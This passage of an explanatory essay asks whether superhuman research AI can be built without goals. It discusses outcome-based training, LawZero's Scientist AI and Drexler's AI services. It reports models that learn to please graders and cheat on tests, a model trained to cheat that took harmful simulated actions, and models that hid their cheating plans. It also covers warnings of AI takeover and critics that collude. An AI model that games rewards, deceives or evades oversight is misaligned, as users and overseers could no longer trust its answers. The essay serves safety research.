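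The pass@*k* result is best supported for the small models and fairly short training runs of early 2025. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) cites the criticism that researchers often stop training after a few hundred steps, before a model has had time to explore. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On tasks it already did well, extra training sometimes narrowed its range, as Yue and colleagues had found.

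Long training runs are also fragile. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a run in which scores on programming problems suddenly collapsed. The researchers recovered by periodically resetting the reference model that limits how far training can drift. Choosing the problems more carefully may also help, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this too can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

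Yue and colleagues reported that one method, training a model to predict a stronger model's written solutions, clearly did widen the model's range. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was allowed. But DeepSeek-R1, like the teacher in the chess case, had learned from outcomes.

### Better sampling instead of training

If outcome-based training mostly makes a model favour reasoning it already considered likely, sampling its answers differently might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this without further training or a checker. A model normally picks each word according to its probability. The paper's method, power sampling, picks whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power, such as 4, which makes the most probable answers far more common.

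This differs from favouring the likeliest next word. Suppose a model starts an answer with "Try" 60% of the time and continues in one of ten equally likely rambling ways, so that each complete answer has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "Let" and always gives the same tidy solution. Raising the first word's probabilities to the fourth power makes "Try" about five times as likely as "Let". Raising the probabilities of complete answers to the fourth power gives the tidy solution a share of 99.5%. A real model has too many possible answers to list, so the program repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the version to which the model assigns a higher probability.

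In single attempts, power sampling did about as well as a leading form of outcome-based training, and sometimes better. It was slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) reached similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (May 2026) cited growing evidence that outcome-based training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it was already capable of. This was encouraging for tool AI because it suggested that developers could get much of the benefit of outcome-based training without rewarding outcomes.

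Results on harder problems have since weakened that hope. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on the same small models. On a fairly easy set of mathematics problems, power sampling added 2 to 4 percentage points over ordinary sampling, and outcome-based training added about 10 more. On AIME problems, power sampling gave no consistent gain, and more of the answers hit the length limit or got stuck repeating themselves.

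Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of one model's gain from training, which had raised its accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the answers but used the trained model's preferred word wherever the two models differed, which happened about 4% of the time. This raised accuracy to 18.4%, recovering about nine-tenths of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, raised accuracy to 13.2% on its own.

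The base model could evidently write nearly all of a good solution, but it lacked the ability to choose well at a few turning points. Using its own most probable words at those points closed little of the gap. In this experiment, that ability came from rewarding outcomes. The result doesn't show that outcome rewards are necessary, but nobody has yet produced the same ability on hard problems by sampling alone.

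### How developers train the best models now

While this debate continues, "every frontier lab is scaling RL" (reinforcement learning), according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). NIST, the American standards institute, also notes that developers have increasingly used it for complex tasks such as software development. The companies publish too little to show how much of a model's ability comes from each stage of training. But IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* credits reinforcement learning with many of AI's gains in reasoning, and the models behind the burst of new mathematics in October 2026 were developed during this period of heavy outcome-based training.

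Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* outlines two kinds of training that a current model goes through after it learns to predict text. One gives the model feedback on its answers in ordinary conversation, to make it helpful and decent. The other sets it large numbers of automatically marked tasks, which teach skills such as programming. Many of these tasks now let the model run programs and use other software over many steps, so the reward depends on what it did as well as what it wrote.

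When training only rewards a model for matching a known number, its answer affects nothing beyond the reward. When the model can edit files or search the internet while working towards a reward, training can also strengthen actions that change its surroundings. A developer who wanted a tool could therefore restrict outcome-based training to problems with fixed answers that the model solves without access to outside systems. DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows that such training alone can greatly improve mathematical ability, but we can't tell from this how far the skill would carry over to laboratory research.

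### What a reward teaches

Training a model to win does not necessarily give it the aim of winning. The reward depends only on what the system does, so two different aims that lead to the same behaviour on every training task earn exactly the same reward. Højmark and colleagues cite an agent in a simple video game that was rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

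A language model might pick up such a habit, or a set of useful skills with no lasting aim. It might also learn to pursue the reward itself, by working out what its grader will reward and doing that. Højmark and colleagues give a small example of this. They asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, alongside a stray block of data that mentioned a grader rewarding even numbers. The model reasoned that it should please the grader and answered 4.

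To measure the tendency properly, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on invented articles and reports. In the first copy's documents, the marker preferred one programming style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred a different one. In the second copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. If the first copy then uses the style its documents link to the marker in 80% of its programs, and the second copy uses that same style in 30%, the 50-point gap measures how strongly the model favours the marker over OpenAI's leadership. They applied the test at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap in the marker's favour grew over the run, while the model's preferences between other authorities stayed small and changed little.

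The beliefs also affected honesty. One task required a model to promise not to use a forbidden program that it needed to finish the job. Late in training, whether the model kept its promise depended much more on whether it believed the marker rewarded honesty.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme test at Anthropic, in which researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 sets of tasks that they knew it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and in simulations it took severely harmful actions to raise its score. Yet it seemed well behaved when it saw no evidence of a grader. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or cared about reward beyond its current task.

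These findings count against the idea that outcome-based training simply gives a model a permanent goal. The Anthropic model pursued whatever the current task rewarded and stopped when the task ended, which is closer to the context-dependent aims that Gillen considered unstable than to one fixed goal. It would still make a bad tool, because a tool has to choose its answers for their accuracy. A model that chooses answers to satisfy whoever is grading them will sometimes give one that only looks right, and the user of a research tool is often the only person grading it.

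Astral Codex Ten calls the apparent separation between marked tasks and ordinary use slightly reassuring but also puzzling. The skills that models learn on marked tasks carry over to ordinary work, or companies would not bother with the training, so one would expect the bad habits to carry over too.

### How often current models cheat

A model is reward hacking when it earns a reward in a way its designers did not intend. At the start of December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often models do this. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports the rates across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Grok 4.7 reached 50.9%, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. TechRadar's *A model that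 cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan as saying that models often pick up the habit in training, when satisfying a check earns the reward even if they skip the real work.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. On CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety introduced earlier in the autumn, Opus 5.5 was again among the models that cheated least, but its rate was 11%. The next best model cheated 39% of the time, and Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek models about three-quarters of the time, according to IT Brew. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its own capability evaluations.

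Outcome-based training probably causes a good deal of this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for MIRI, cites evidence that models given more of it cheat more, and Qi and colleagues found that their model made no unauthorised attacks before they trained it to cheat. But Rogero points out that prediction training can go wrong in a similar way. Researchers trained a network to recognise pneumonia in chest scans, and it learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, because some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The network found this shortcut without trying to influence anyone, so training a tool without rewards would prevent only some failures.

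The rates also vary widely. OpenAI and Anthropic use outcome-based training heavily, and their models took the top seven places on Gray Swan's list. The method therefore does not inevitably lead to cheating on that scale. It is harder to say whether those models have better aims or are only better at recognising a test because, as Højmark and colleagues warn, a model that aims for high scores may also get them on tests of honesty.

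In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano warned that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He argued that current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties sometimes teach a model to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. Rogero likewise describes how, when training punished models for openly planning to cheat, some learned to hide the plan and kept cheating.

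Christiano stressed that no model supports a precise figure and that any number is a personal opinion. He would put the chance of a takeover near 50% if companies built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He hopes the actual chance is much lower because companies will not build it that way. Two months earlier, his estimate had been 15% within three years, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

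Years earlier, Christiano had objected to the argument that skill at long tasks amounts to wanting something. The lectures are consistent with that objection because they attribute the danger to how companies train models, not to ability itself. The warning is therefore a strong reason to look for another way to train models, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

### Where better-than-human answers come from

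Some superhuman systems have never received a reward for an outcome. AlphaFold and the new hurricane models learned by prediction, and they beat people because they were trained on measurements of nature. A measured protein structure or a storm's recorded track is more accurate than any expert's guess, so a model that learns to predict it can outperform the experts. The data therefore limits how good a model trained by prediction can become, and that limit is human level only when the data is human output.

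For research, the question becomes who or what could supply better answers than people have. Nature does so slowly, at the rate of experiments and clinical trials. A stronger program can do it quickly, but somebody has to train that program. A checker can also sort a model's own attempts, and a developer might hope to stay within prediction training by keeping the right ones and training the model to predict them. This turns out to be outcome-based training under another name. If *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then the change to the model that most increases its expected reward is the average of

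*r* × (the change that makes the attempt more likely),

which is what one gets by throwing away the wrong attempts and predicting the rest. As with AlphaZero, the model's own results decide what it learns from.

The strongest Go programs, chess engines and reasoning models were all trained with rewards for outcomes, or learned from a system that was. Outcome-based training is therefore the proven route to top performance on problems that take many steps, though this doesn't prove that no other route exists. Companies adopted the method because it worked, and had little commercial reason to spend comparable sums on an alternative. None of the experiments on small models shows what a much larger predictor, with better data and more time to compute, could do without such rewards.

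## Could a system trained only to predict do a researcher's planning?

LawZero hopes to train a very large predictor without ever rewarding it for an outcome. Its design, the Scientist AI, is the most developed proposal for a superintelligence with no goals. Bengio and colleagues described it without equations in 2025, and a mathematical version followed in 2026.

The core of the design is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement *y* and some background *x* and returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), its estimate of the probability that *y* is true given *x*. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor might return 0.05. Because the Predictor only estimates probabilities, it cannot write a research plan, but it can estimate whether a plan from another source would work.

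### Separating what people say from what is true

A language model learns to predict what people would write next, including their mistakes, lies and ambitions. The Scientist AI would learn from much the same text, but a program would first label measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and everything else as a record that a particular source said something at a particular time. Such a record is true even if the statement is false. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that if the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model would start producing that claim too. The Scientist AI would only learn more about the people who say it from the same text.

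The design then treats the truth of each claim as a hidden variable, which the Predictor never observes but has to estimate because it helps to explain the data. Suppose a compound has a 10% chance of blocking a certain enzyme, and its maker announces that it does. The company would announce this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.3 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the compound works is now

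0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

If an independent laboratory reports the same result, the probability that the compound works rises to 0.84, given that the laboratory would report it with probability 0.8 if the compound works and 0.05 if it doesn't. A thousand websites that copy the company's press release hardly change that probability, because the press release alone explains why they all report the result.

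The full set of such probabilities is a Bayesian posterior, *P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ), where *D*ₙ is the labelled data and *P*₀ is the prior. The prior gives each theory of the world a starting probability, which is higher for theories with shorter descriptions. No computer could calculate this posterior exactly, so training instead minimises a penalty that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers match the posterior on every question. More computing power should therefore bring the Predictor's answers closer to what the data support, though the data may support a wrong answer.

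For harder questions, a second network called the Explainer writes down statements that might matter, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is, and the system averages its answer over several sets of statements. When the data record that somebody made a claim, the Explainer must list the claim's truth among the possible reasons they made it. The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, even in subjects like history where nearly all the data are things people said. Fornasiere and colleagues would allow the Explainer to be misleading or self-serving, because the Predictor checks whatever it writes. They compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier uses hints from a powerful, untrusted prover.

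### One research question, step by step

Suppose again that a laboratory wants a drug for a disease that no existing drug can treat. It can't just ask the Predictor what to do, because the Predictor accepts only statements that are true or false. With made-up numbers, the work might go like this:

1. People write down the goal *G*, for example "patients recover within a year without serious side effects", and enter it into the scaffold.
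2. The Explainer proposes possible causes of the disease. The Predictor gives a probability of 0.6 to an overactive enzyme and 0.4 to a faulty immune response.
3. The scaffold collects candidate plans from people or from another model. One plan is to block the enzyme, and another is to calm the immune system.
4. The Predictor estimates how likely each plan is to achieve *G*. Blocking the enzyme has a 50% chance if the enzyme is to blame and a 5% chance if it isn't, so its overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32%. Calming the immune system has a 2% chance in the first case and 60% in the second, or about 25% overall.
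5. Another component suggests experiments that would help to tell the two causes apart. People run one and add the result to the background *x* for the next round.
6. Before the scaffold shows an answer, a guardrail checks whether releasing it would be too dangerous.

The goal enters in step 1 as text, and only the scaffold uses it to rank plans. The Predictor would use exactly the same method to estimate the chance of making patients worse. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the same division of labour, in which the scaffold receives the goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, and the Predictor forecasts their effects.

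Much of what people would call planning therefore happens in step 3, outside the Predictor. Good estimates of the two listed plans' chances of success are little help if a third plan would have a 90% chance and nothing in the system generates it.

Bengio and colleagues give more detail in the 2025 paper, where they would train a network to propose each experiment with a probability proportional to its expected information gain. If three experiments scored 1, 3 and 6, the network would propose them 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, whereas a network trained only to maximise the score would settle on the third. The system learns the scores efficiently by repeatedly picking an experiment, drawing a theory from its posterior, and drawing a result that the theory predicts, without using real results to reward the network.

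A developer could train a generator of research plans in the same way, using the Predictor's estimate of *G* as the score. This would be outcome-based training that uses predicted outcomes instead of real ones. The generator would then be goal-directed like a chess engine, but its goal would be a sentence that people can read and replace.

The guardrail also uses the Predictor. It estimates the probability of a harm that the designers have specified, both if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by at least a threshold α. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a recipe would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance of harm if the system releases this figure. If the probability of harm would otherwise be 1%, releasing the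 figure raises the log-odds by about 3.7. With α set at 0.1, the system would return "no prediction". It would show a drug plan that raised the probability of harm from 1% to 1.05%, because the log-odds would rise by only 0.05.

Small increases can add up, though. If a hundred answers each added 0.05 to the log-odds of harm, the probability of harm would rise from 1% to 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole series of answers, and say that developers must check or assume that the system stays within it.

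### Keeping consequences out of training

The design's main safety feature is consequence-invariant training, which means that nothing in training may reward, penalise or rank a Predictor for the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. Developers therefore can't use reinforcement learning from users' reactions. They also can't keep whichever version of the network forecast best after release, because a version could do well by making the world easier to predict. They may still train the Predictor to answer questions about consequences, and they may include what happened after release in later training data, but only as evidence.

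Ordinary prediction training on a fixed body of text already follows this rule. The Scientist AI differs from a plain language model mainly in its labelled data and hidden variables. LawZero hopes these will keep the Predictor from picking up the aims of the people who wrote the text.

The 2026 paper also defines the property mathematically, by swapping futures that the prior treats as equally likely. Suppose a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. Swapping up and down turns a Predictor that would steer the number towards +5 into one that would steer it towards −5, so consequence-invariant training must treat the two exactly alike. But steering towards 0 is unchanged by the swap, so the definition doesn't rule out a preference for it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, and also that the property would be hard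 to confirm from a network's behaviour.

### The safety bound

Real training would only bring the Predictor close to the posterior, so its safety depends on the errors that remain. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a chosen limit. Their main theorem is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

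To see what the two factors mean, imagine taking all the networks that random initialisation could produce and grouping them by their training penalty. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. Some invented values show how the bound behaves:

| R_shell | C_bad | Upper limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
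| 1 in a trillion | 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 100 |

The bound is uninformative in the last two rows, because no probability can exceed 1. It holds because, in each group, the share of dangerous networks after training is at most C_bad times the share before, and the share before is at most R_shell. The bound is reassuring only if both factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

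They expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they consider would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user. If 1% of networks made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

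Treating these mistakes as independent is misleading, because neural networks generalise. A network that had learned to underestimate the danger of friendly-sounding replies could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. If one network in 10,000 in some group had learned such a rule, R_shell would be at least 1 in 10,000, and a C_bad of 10,000 would be enough to make the bound useless. Researchers could show that R_shell is too large by finding many dangerous networks with similar penalties, but failing to find any would be much weaker evidence that R_shell is small enough.

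A simpler argument doesn't need C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then as safe as a guardrail based on the posterior would be. But we can't tell from this argument how much computing power is enough.

Bengio and colleagues are open about what their safety argument leaves out. It does not cover:

- harm from honest mistakes, when the Predictor has too little data or computing power
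- people who deliberately misuse accurate answers
- dangers that the posterior itself underestimates because the data contain too little about them
- attacks through specially written questions, or through a rigged prior or dataset
- several Predictors that affect one another
- agents that developers build around the Predictor

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, likewise describes the result as a formal case based on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The paper specifies what the data-labeling program must do but does not provide such a program.

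### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecaster can be accurate by making its forecast come true. LawZero's example is a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup, predicts that his team will lose, and then plays badly on purpose. The Predictor can't directly cause what it predicts, but people act on its answers, and that can affect the outcome.

Suppose a drug programme will keep its funding only if a published forecast puts its chance of success above 50%. The programme has a 60% chance of success with funding and a 5% chance without it. Forecasts of 60% and 5% would both be accurate, and the choice between them determines whether the programme keeps its funding.

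The reply from Bengio and colleagues is that the Predictor shouldn't pick. The scaffold looks for a figure *q* that would still be right after publication:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*)).

The "do" means that the Predictor treats publication as an action with effects, not as a clue about the past. If several figures qualify, the scaffold chooses by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as preferring the figure with the lowest risk of harm. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. If no figure qualifies, the scaffold publishes the one that comes closest.

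Another solution in the 2025 paper is to ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer. This removes the Predictor's influence, but the answer then describes a world in which nobody is using the tool. Both approaches require good estimates for situations that may never occur, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. Still, a written rule is a good answer to the worry about hidden goals. The Predictor's influence also matters less in chemistry than in funding, because a forecast doesn't change how a compound binds to an enzyme.

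### Hidden aims and hidden knowledge

Training can produce a network that contains a search process with a target of its own, which researchers call an inner optimiser. They usually compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who want many other things. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues gave several reasons to think an inner optimiser is unlikely to arise in the Scientist AI. The prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit in its description, so 10 bits of hidden instructions make the theory 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less likely. Any computing power the network uses for scheming is also unavailable for accurate prediction. And the Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, which makes it harder to carry out a long plan.

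But a hidden aim might barely raise the training penalty. If a network answers honestly except on 100 crucial questions in a billion, and each dishonest answer adds 5 to its penalty, its average penalty rises by 0.0000005, which could easily be lost in the noise of training. The 2026 paper proposes making safety questions a substantial part of training, so that errors on them raise the average penalty more. That should help with dangers that the developers thought to ask about. For other dangers, Bengio and colleagues rely on dangerous networks being rare, so their reply again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

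A related problem is how to get a network to report what it has worked out. Christiano and two colleagues described it in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The Predictor might learn that "this drug is safe" means the drug is safe, or that it means experts would conclude it is. The two readings agree on every drug that experts have judged correctly.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the statement has to fit measurements, paraphrases, contradictions and claims from many sources, and that the truth usually explains all of these more simply than a substitute would. They suggest testing this by asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something people say. They accept that they have only partly solved the problem, because a network may contain information that it can't express in words. This is a serious limit for a superhuman research tool, because it would be most valuable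 on questions that experts get wrong, and nobody has the correct answers to those questions to test it against.

### Predictors that imitate agents

A system without goals can still reproduce the behaviour of something that has them. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, describes a language model as a simulator that has no goals of its own but can play many characters, some of which may have goals. The prompt helps determine which character appears. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) explores how people might use such a model safely by choosing what it predicts. For example, a laboratory could ask it to predict the text of a paper that describes a cure. The worry is that the model might predict a paper by a powerful AI with its own aims, and so write what that AI would write.

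Suppose the model assigns a 1% probability to a future paper coming from such an AI, and that half of the AIs' papers contain a cure, compared with 0.1% of people's papers. Once the laboratory specifies that the paper contains a cure, the probability that an AI wrote it is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%. This problem gets worse as requests go further beyond what people can do.

The Predictor avoids much of this because it doesn't continue text. It can estimate what a dangerous AI would do, but it returns a probability instead of imitating that AI. Bengio and colleagues also planned to train the final version from scratch, because a language model would already tend to imitate humans. However, some component still has to write the candidate plans, and that component could imitate anyone. Fornasiere and colleagues would prevent members of the public from asking about the behaviour of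 agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. This would block some dangerous questions, but asking what an expert would do is also one of the most natural ways to ask for a research plan.

### Do useful plans bring agency back?

*Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical forum post, argues that the system would be unsafe if it worked. If asked how to cure cancer, it might return a plan that includes building an AI agent to find the cure. The Predictor might correctly rate this plan as the most likely to succeed, without having chosen it. Either the guardrail or the people reading the plan would have to recognise the danger.

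Bengio now intends to turn the Predictor into an agent anyway. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he explained that an honest predictor can estimate the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. A program that keeps choosing actions with high estimates is an agent. This agent is essentially the "master program" that Tallinn described to Karnofsky in 2011, with a safety condition added.

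Bengio recognises that such a program could exploit the Predictor's mistakes. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one dangerous plan in a million. A scientist who considers ten plans will almost never come across one of these mistakes. A program that considers 100 million dangerous plans will find about 100, and it will choose one of them if that plan has the highest estimated chance of success. Bengio proposes that the system estimate how reliable each of its answers is and reject an action when the estimate is too low. This would catch mistakes in answers the system rates as unreliable, but not in answers it wrongly rates as reliable.

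LawZero lists agents among its current research directions. An agent built this way might be safer than today's agents, because people could inspect the code that defines its goals. But it would not be a tool AI, and the 2026 theorem doesn't apply to it.

The forum post also argues that the Scientist AI would be bad at science. Data can show that two things tend to occur together, but not which causes the other, unless somebody intervenes or makes further assumptions. A reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally come before effects and people usually describe causes correctly. The post's author answered that a system relying on such assumptions would only index what people already know.

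This argument doesn't account for the interventions already in the data. The record of a randomised trial is evidence about cause and effect, even for a system that took no part in the trial. People can also run new experiments that the system suggests. The post is more convincing on the practical point that a laboratory whose AI explores freely may get ahead of one whose AI has to wait for people.

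### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. The research listed on LawZero's website includes one experiment, but it tested existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, not the Scientist AI. Researchers switched off some of a model's internal signals, or added noise to them, at one sentence, then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. It often answered with perfect accuracy. The result suggests that a model might be able to notice that it is being trained, but it doesn't show whether anyone can train an honest Predictor. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that work on the Scientist AI was under way and that they were evaluating each component at increasing scales.

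Money is another obstacle. Training a model to compete with the leading ones would cost billions of dollars. Robert Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview in April 2026, reports that LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists and hoped to reach hundreds of millions with government support. In the short term, LawZero plans to adapt existing language models into guardrails that check what other AI systems do.

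Bengio thinks the Scientist AI might be more capable than current models as well as more honest. Wiblin was sceptical because, if so, companies would have good reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that the mathematics was not yet public, and that competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to their current methods. Critics cited in Wiblin's summary also worry that the design will arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are improving so quickly.

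### Would it be free of goals?

The Predictor is more likely to be free of goals than any commercial language model. Its training would never reward it for what happens after it answers, and it would have no memory in which to keep a plan. A goal could still arise by accident, or the labelled text could teach the network to imitate the people who wrote it. Researchers could test small versions for both problems, but a large network might be able to hide a goal that a small one could not.

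This applies only to the Predictor. If Barnett and Gillen are right that research in the physical world requires searching for steps that lead to a result, the Scientist AI would need to do that too. The scaffold and the plan generator would do most of the searching, working towards a goal that people had written down.

### Would it be good enough at research?

A Predictor's lack of goals is not evidence that it is capable. As Bengio and colleagues note, a Predictor that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly consequence-invariant. An honest Predictor with too little evidence might be almost as useless, because it might give every plan for curing the disease a 2% chance of working.

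Estimating a plan's chance of success is itself difficult. If a cure will take ten years to develop, its chance of success depends on how the laboratory responds to obstacles that nobody has listed. The Predictor would have to anticipate the obstacles and the responses, which is a large part of what a planner does. Bengio and colleagues argue that the design could in principle predict text as well as a language model trained with the same data and computing power. But they treat this as an engineering requirement and have not tested whether current training methods meet it.

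Finding new ideas is harder still. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to looking for mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The climber can measure the height of any spot and guess from the terrain where other peaks might be, but can never be sure of having found them all. Bengio and colleagues would give the system every theory that scientists have already proposed, so that it doesn't miss any of those. A superintelligent researcher would also have to find theories no one has proposed, and the Predictor can't assess a theory or a plan until something proposes it.

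Nobody has shown that a generator can learn to plan research without rewards for real outcomes. Sampling has drawn better reasoning out of base models on easier mathematics, but not reliably on hard problems. The Scientist AI probably has its best chance in mathematics, because a proof checker can verify which of the Explainer's sketches led to a proof, and the Explainer can learn from the results. That would be outcome-based training, but the outcomes could be checked entirely by computer. In laboratory science, the generator would have only the Predictor's estimates to learn from until somebody ran the experiment. The harder it searched for plans with high estimates, the more of its top-rated plans would be ones the Predictor had overrated.

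## Can research be divided among services with narrow tasks?

The Scientist AI relies on one very good estimator and a separate source of plans. The work could be divided much further. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that superhuman ability could come from a large collection of AI services, each of which does a narrow job for a client and then stops.

A service delivers a limited result to a client, which may be a person or another program, using limited computing power and time. Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system could use superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate a text well, without having any aim beyond translating it.

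No fixed list of services could cover all intellectual work, so some services develop new ones. If no service designs heat shields, a development service can find out what customers need, then build and test a service that does. Drexler calls the whole collection "comprehensive AI services". The collection would be general because it could keep adding abilities, even if each service were narrow. A finished service wouldn't have to keep learning to count as intelligent, just as a brilliant scientist would still count as intelligent if an injury left the scientist unable to form new memories.

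### How the services would work together

For a new heat shield, the scheme would go roughly like this:

1. A conversational service finds out what the engineers want, from their words, sketches and earlier designs.
2. Another service turns this into a formal specification.
3. A design service repeatedly generates candidates, simulates them and scores them against the specification.
4. Competing services criticise the best designs and look for risks.
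5. People choose a design, and developers use the experience to improve the next version of each service.

Drexler points out that human engineers already organise design work in much this way. A single general AI would have to do the same jobs internally, where people would find them harder to inspect.

The same reasoning applies to medicine. Soares imagined telling a superintelligence to cure cancer, and warned that it might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler sees little reason for developers to train one system on all of cancer research as a single task. They would more naturally build separate services to model cells, run experiments and compare proposals, and none of these services would need a definition of human welfare. The law already requires people to oversee clinical trials.

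### Why no service would need a goal about the wider world

Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People usually cite this as a warning that a highly intelligent machine could have a terrible goal, but Drexler notes that such a machine could equally well have a small one, such as finishing a translation. Agents with goals about the future have reason to preserve themselves and gather resources, but an agent whose goal expires in ten seconds has little reason to do either.

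A narrow subject doesn't guarantee a limited goal, though. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, observing around 1990 that a machine trying to play the best possible chess could benefit from turning everything within reach into chess hardware. Richard Ngo, who wrote the sceptical *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), asked whether a service would seize extra resources if it saw how to. Shah replied that it would, and that the hope is that doing so won't pay off within the time allowed. That hope is reasonable for a service with ten seconds to translate a text, but much less so for one with a year to plan a clinical trial.

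Drexler also expects training to remove goals unrelated to the task, much as designers leave passenger seats out of a racing car. If developers penalise a service for the computing it uses, thinking about anything outside the task lowers its score. But this works only if such thinking doesn't raise the score in other ways. Working out what a grader will reward can raise a model's score, so stronger optimisation can reinforce this habit instead of removing it. OpenAI's o3, for example, favoured its grader's preferences more strongly as training went on.

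Services that give advice can succeed by manipulating the client. Let *V*(*a*) be the value of following advice *a*, and *P*(*a*) the chance that the client follows it. If ignored advice achieves nothing, an adviser trained to get results will maximise *P*(*a*) × *V*(*a*). Suppose a thorough plan is worth 10 and clients accept it half the time, while a flattering plan is worth 7 and they accept it nine times in ten. The adviser will offer the flattering plan, which scores 6.3 to the thorough plan's 5. Drexler would train the adviser on *V*(*a*) alone, which favours the thorough plan and gives the adviser no reason to persuade clients to accept it. Karnofsky's program scores plans the same way. But developers can observe *V* only for advice that somebody followed. For other advice, they need a good simulator or predictor.

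People could also have services check each other's work. If five critics each have a 70% chance of spotting a deceptive design, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. Drexler argues that collusion would be difficult among services with different training, information and roles, especially if they kept no memory between tasks. But if the five critics are copies of one language model and share its blind spot, all five may miss the design 30% of the time.

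### Do survival drives come from evolution?

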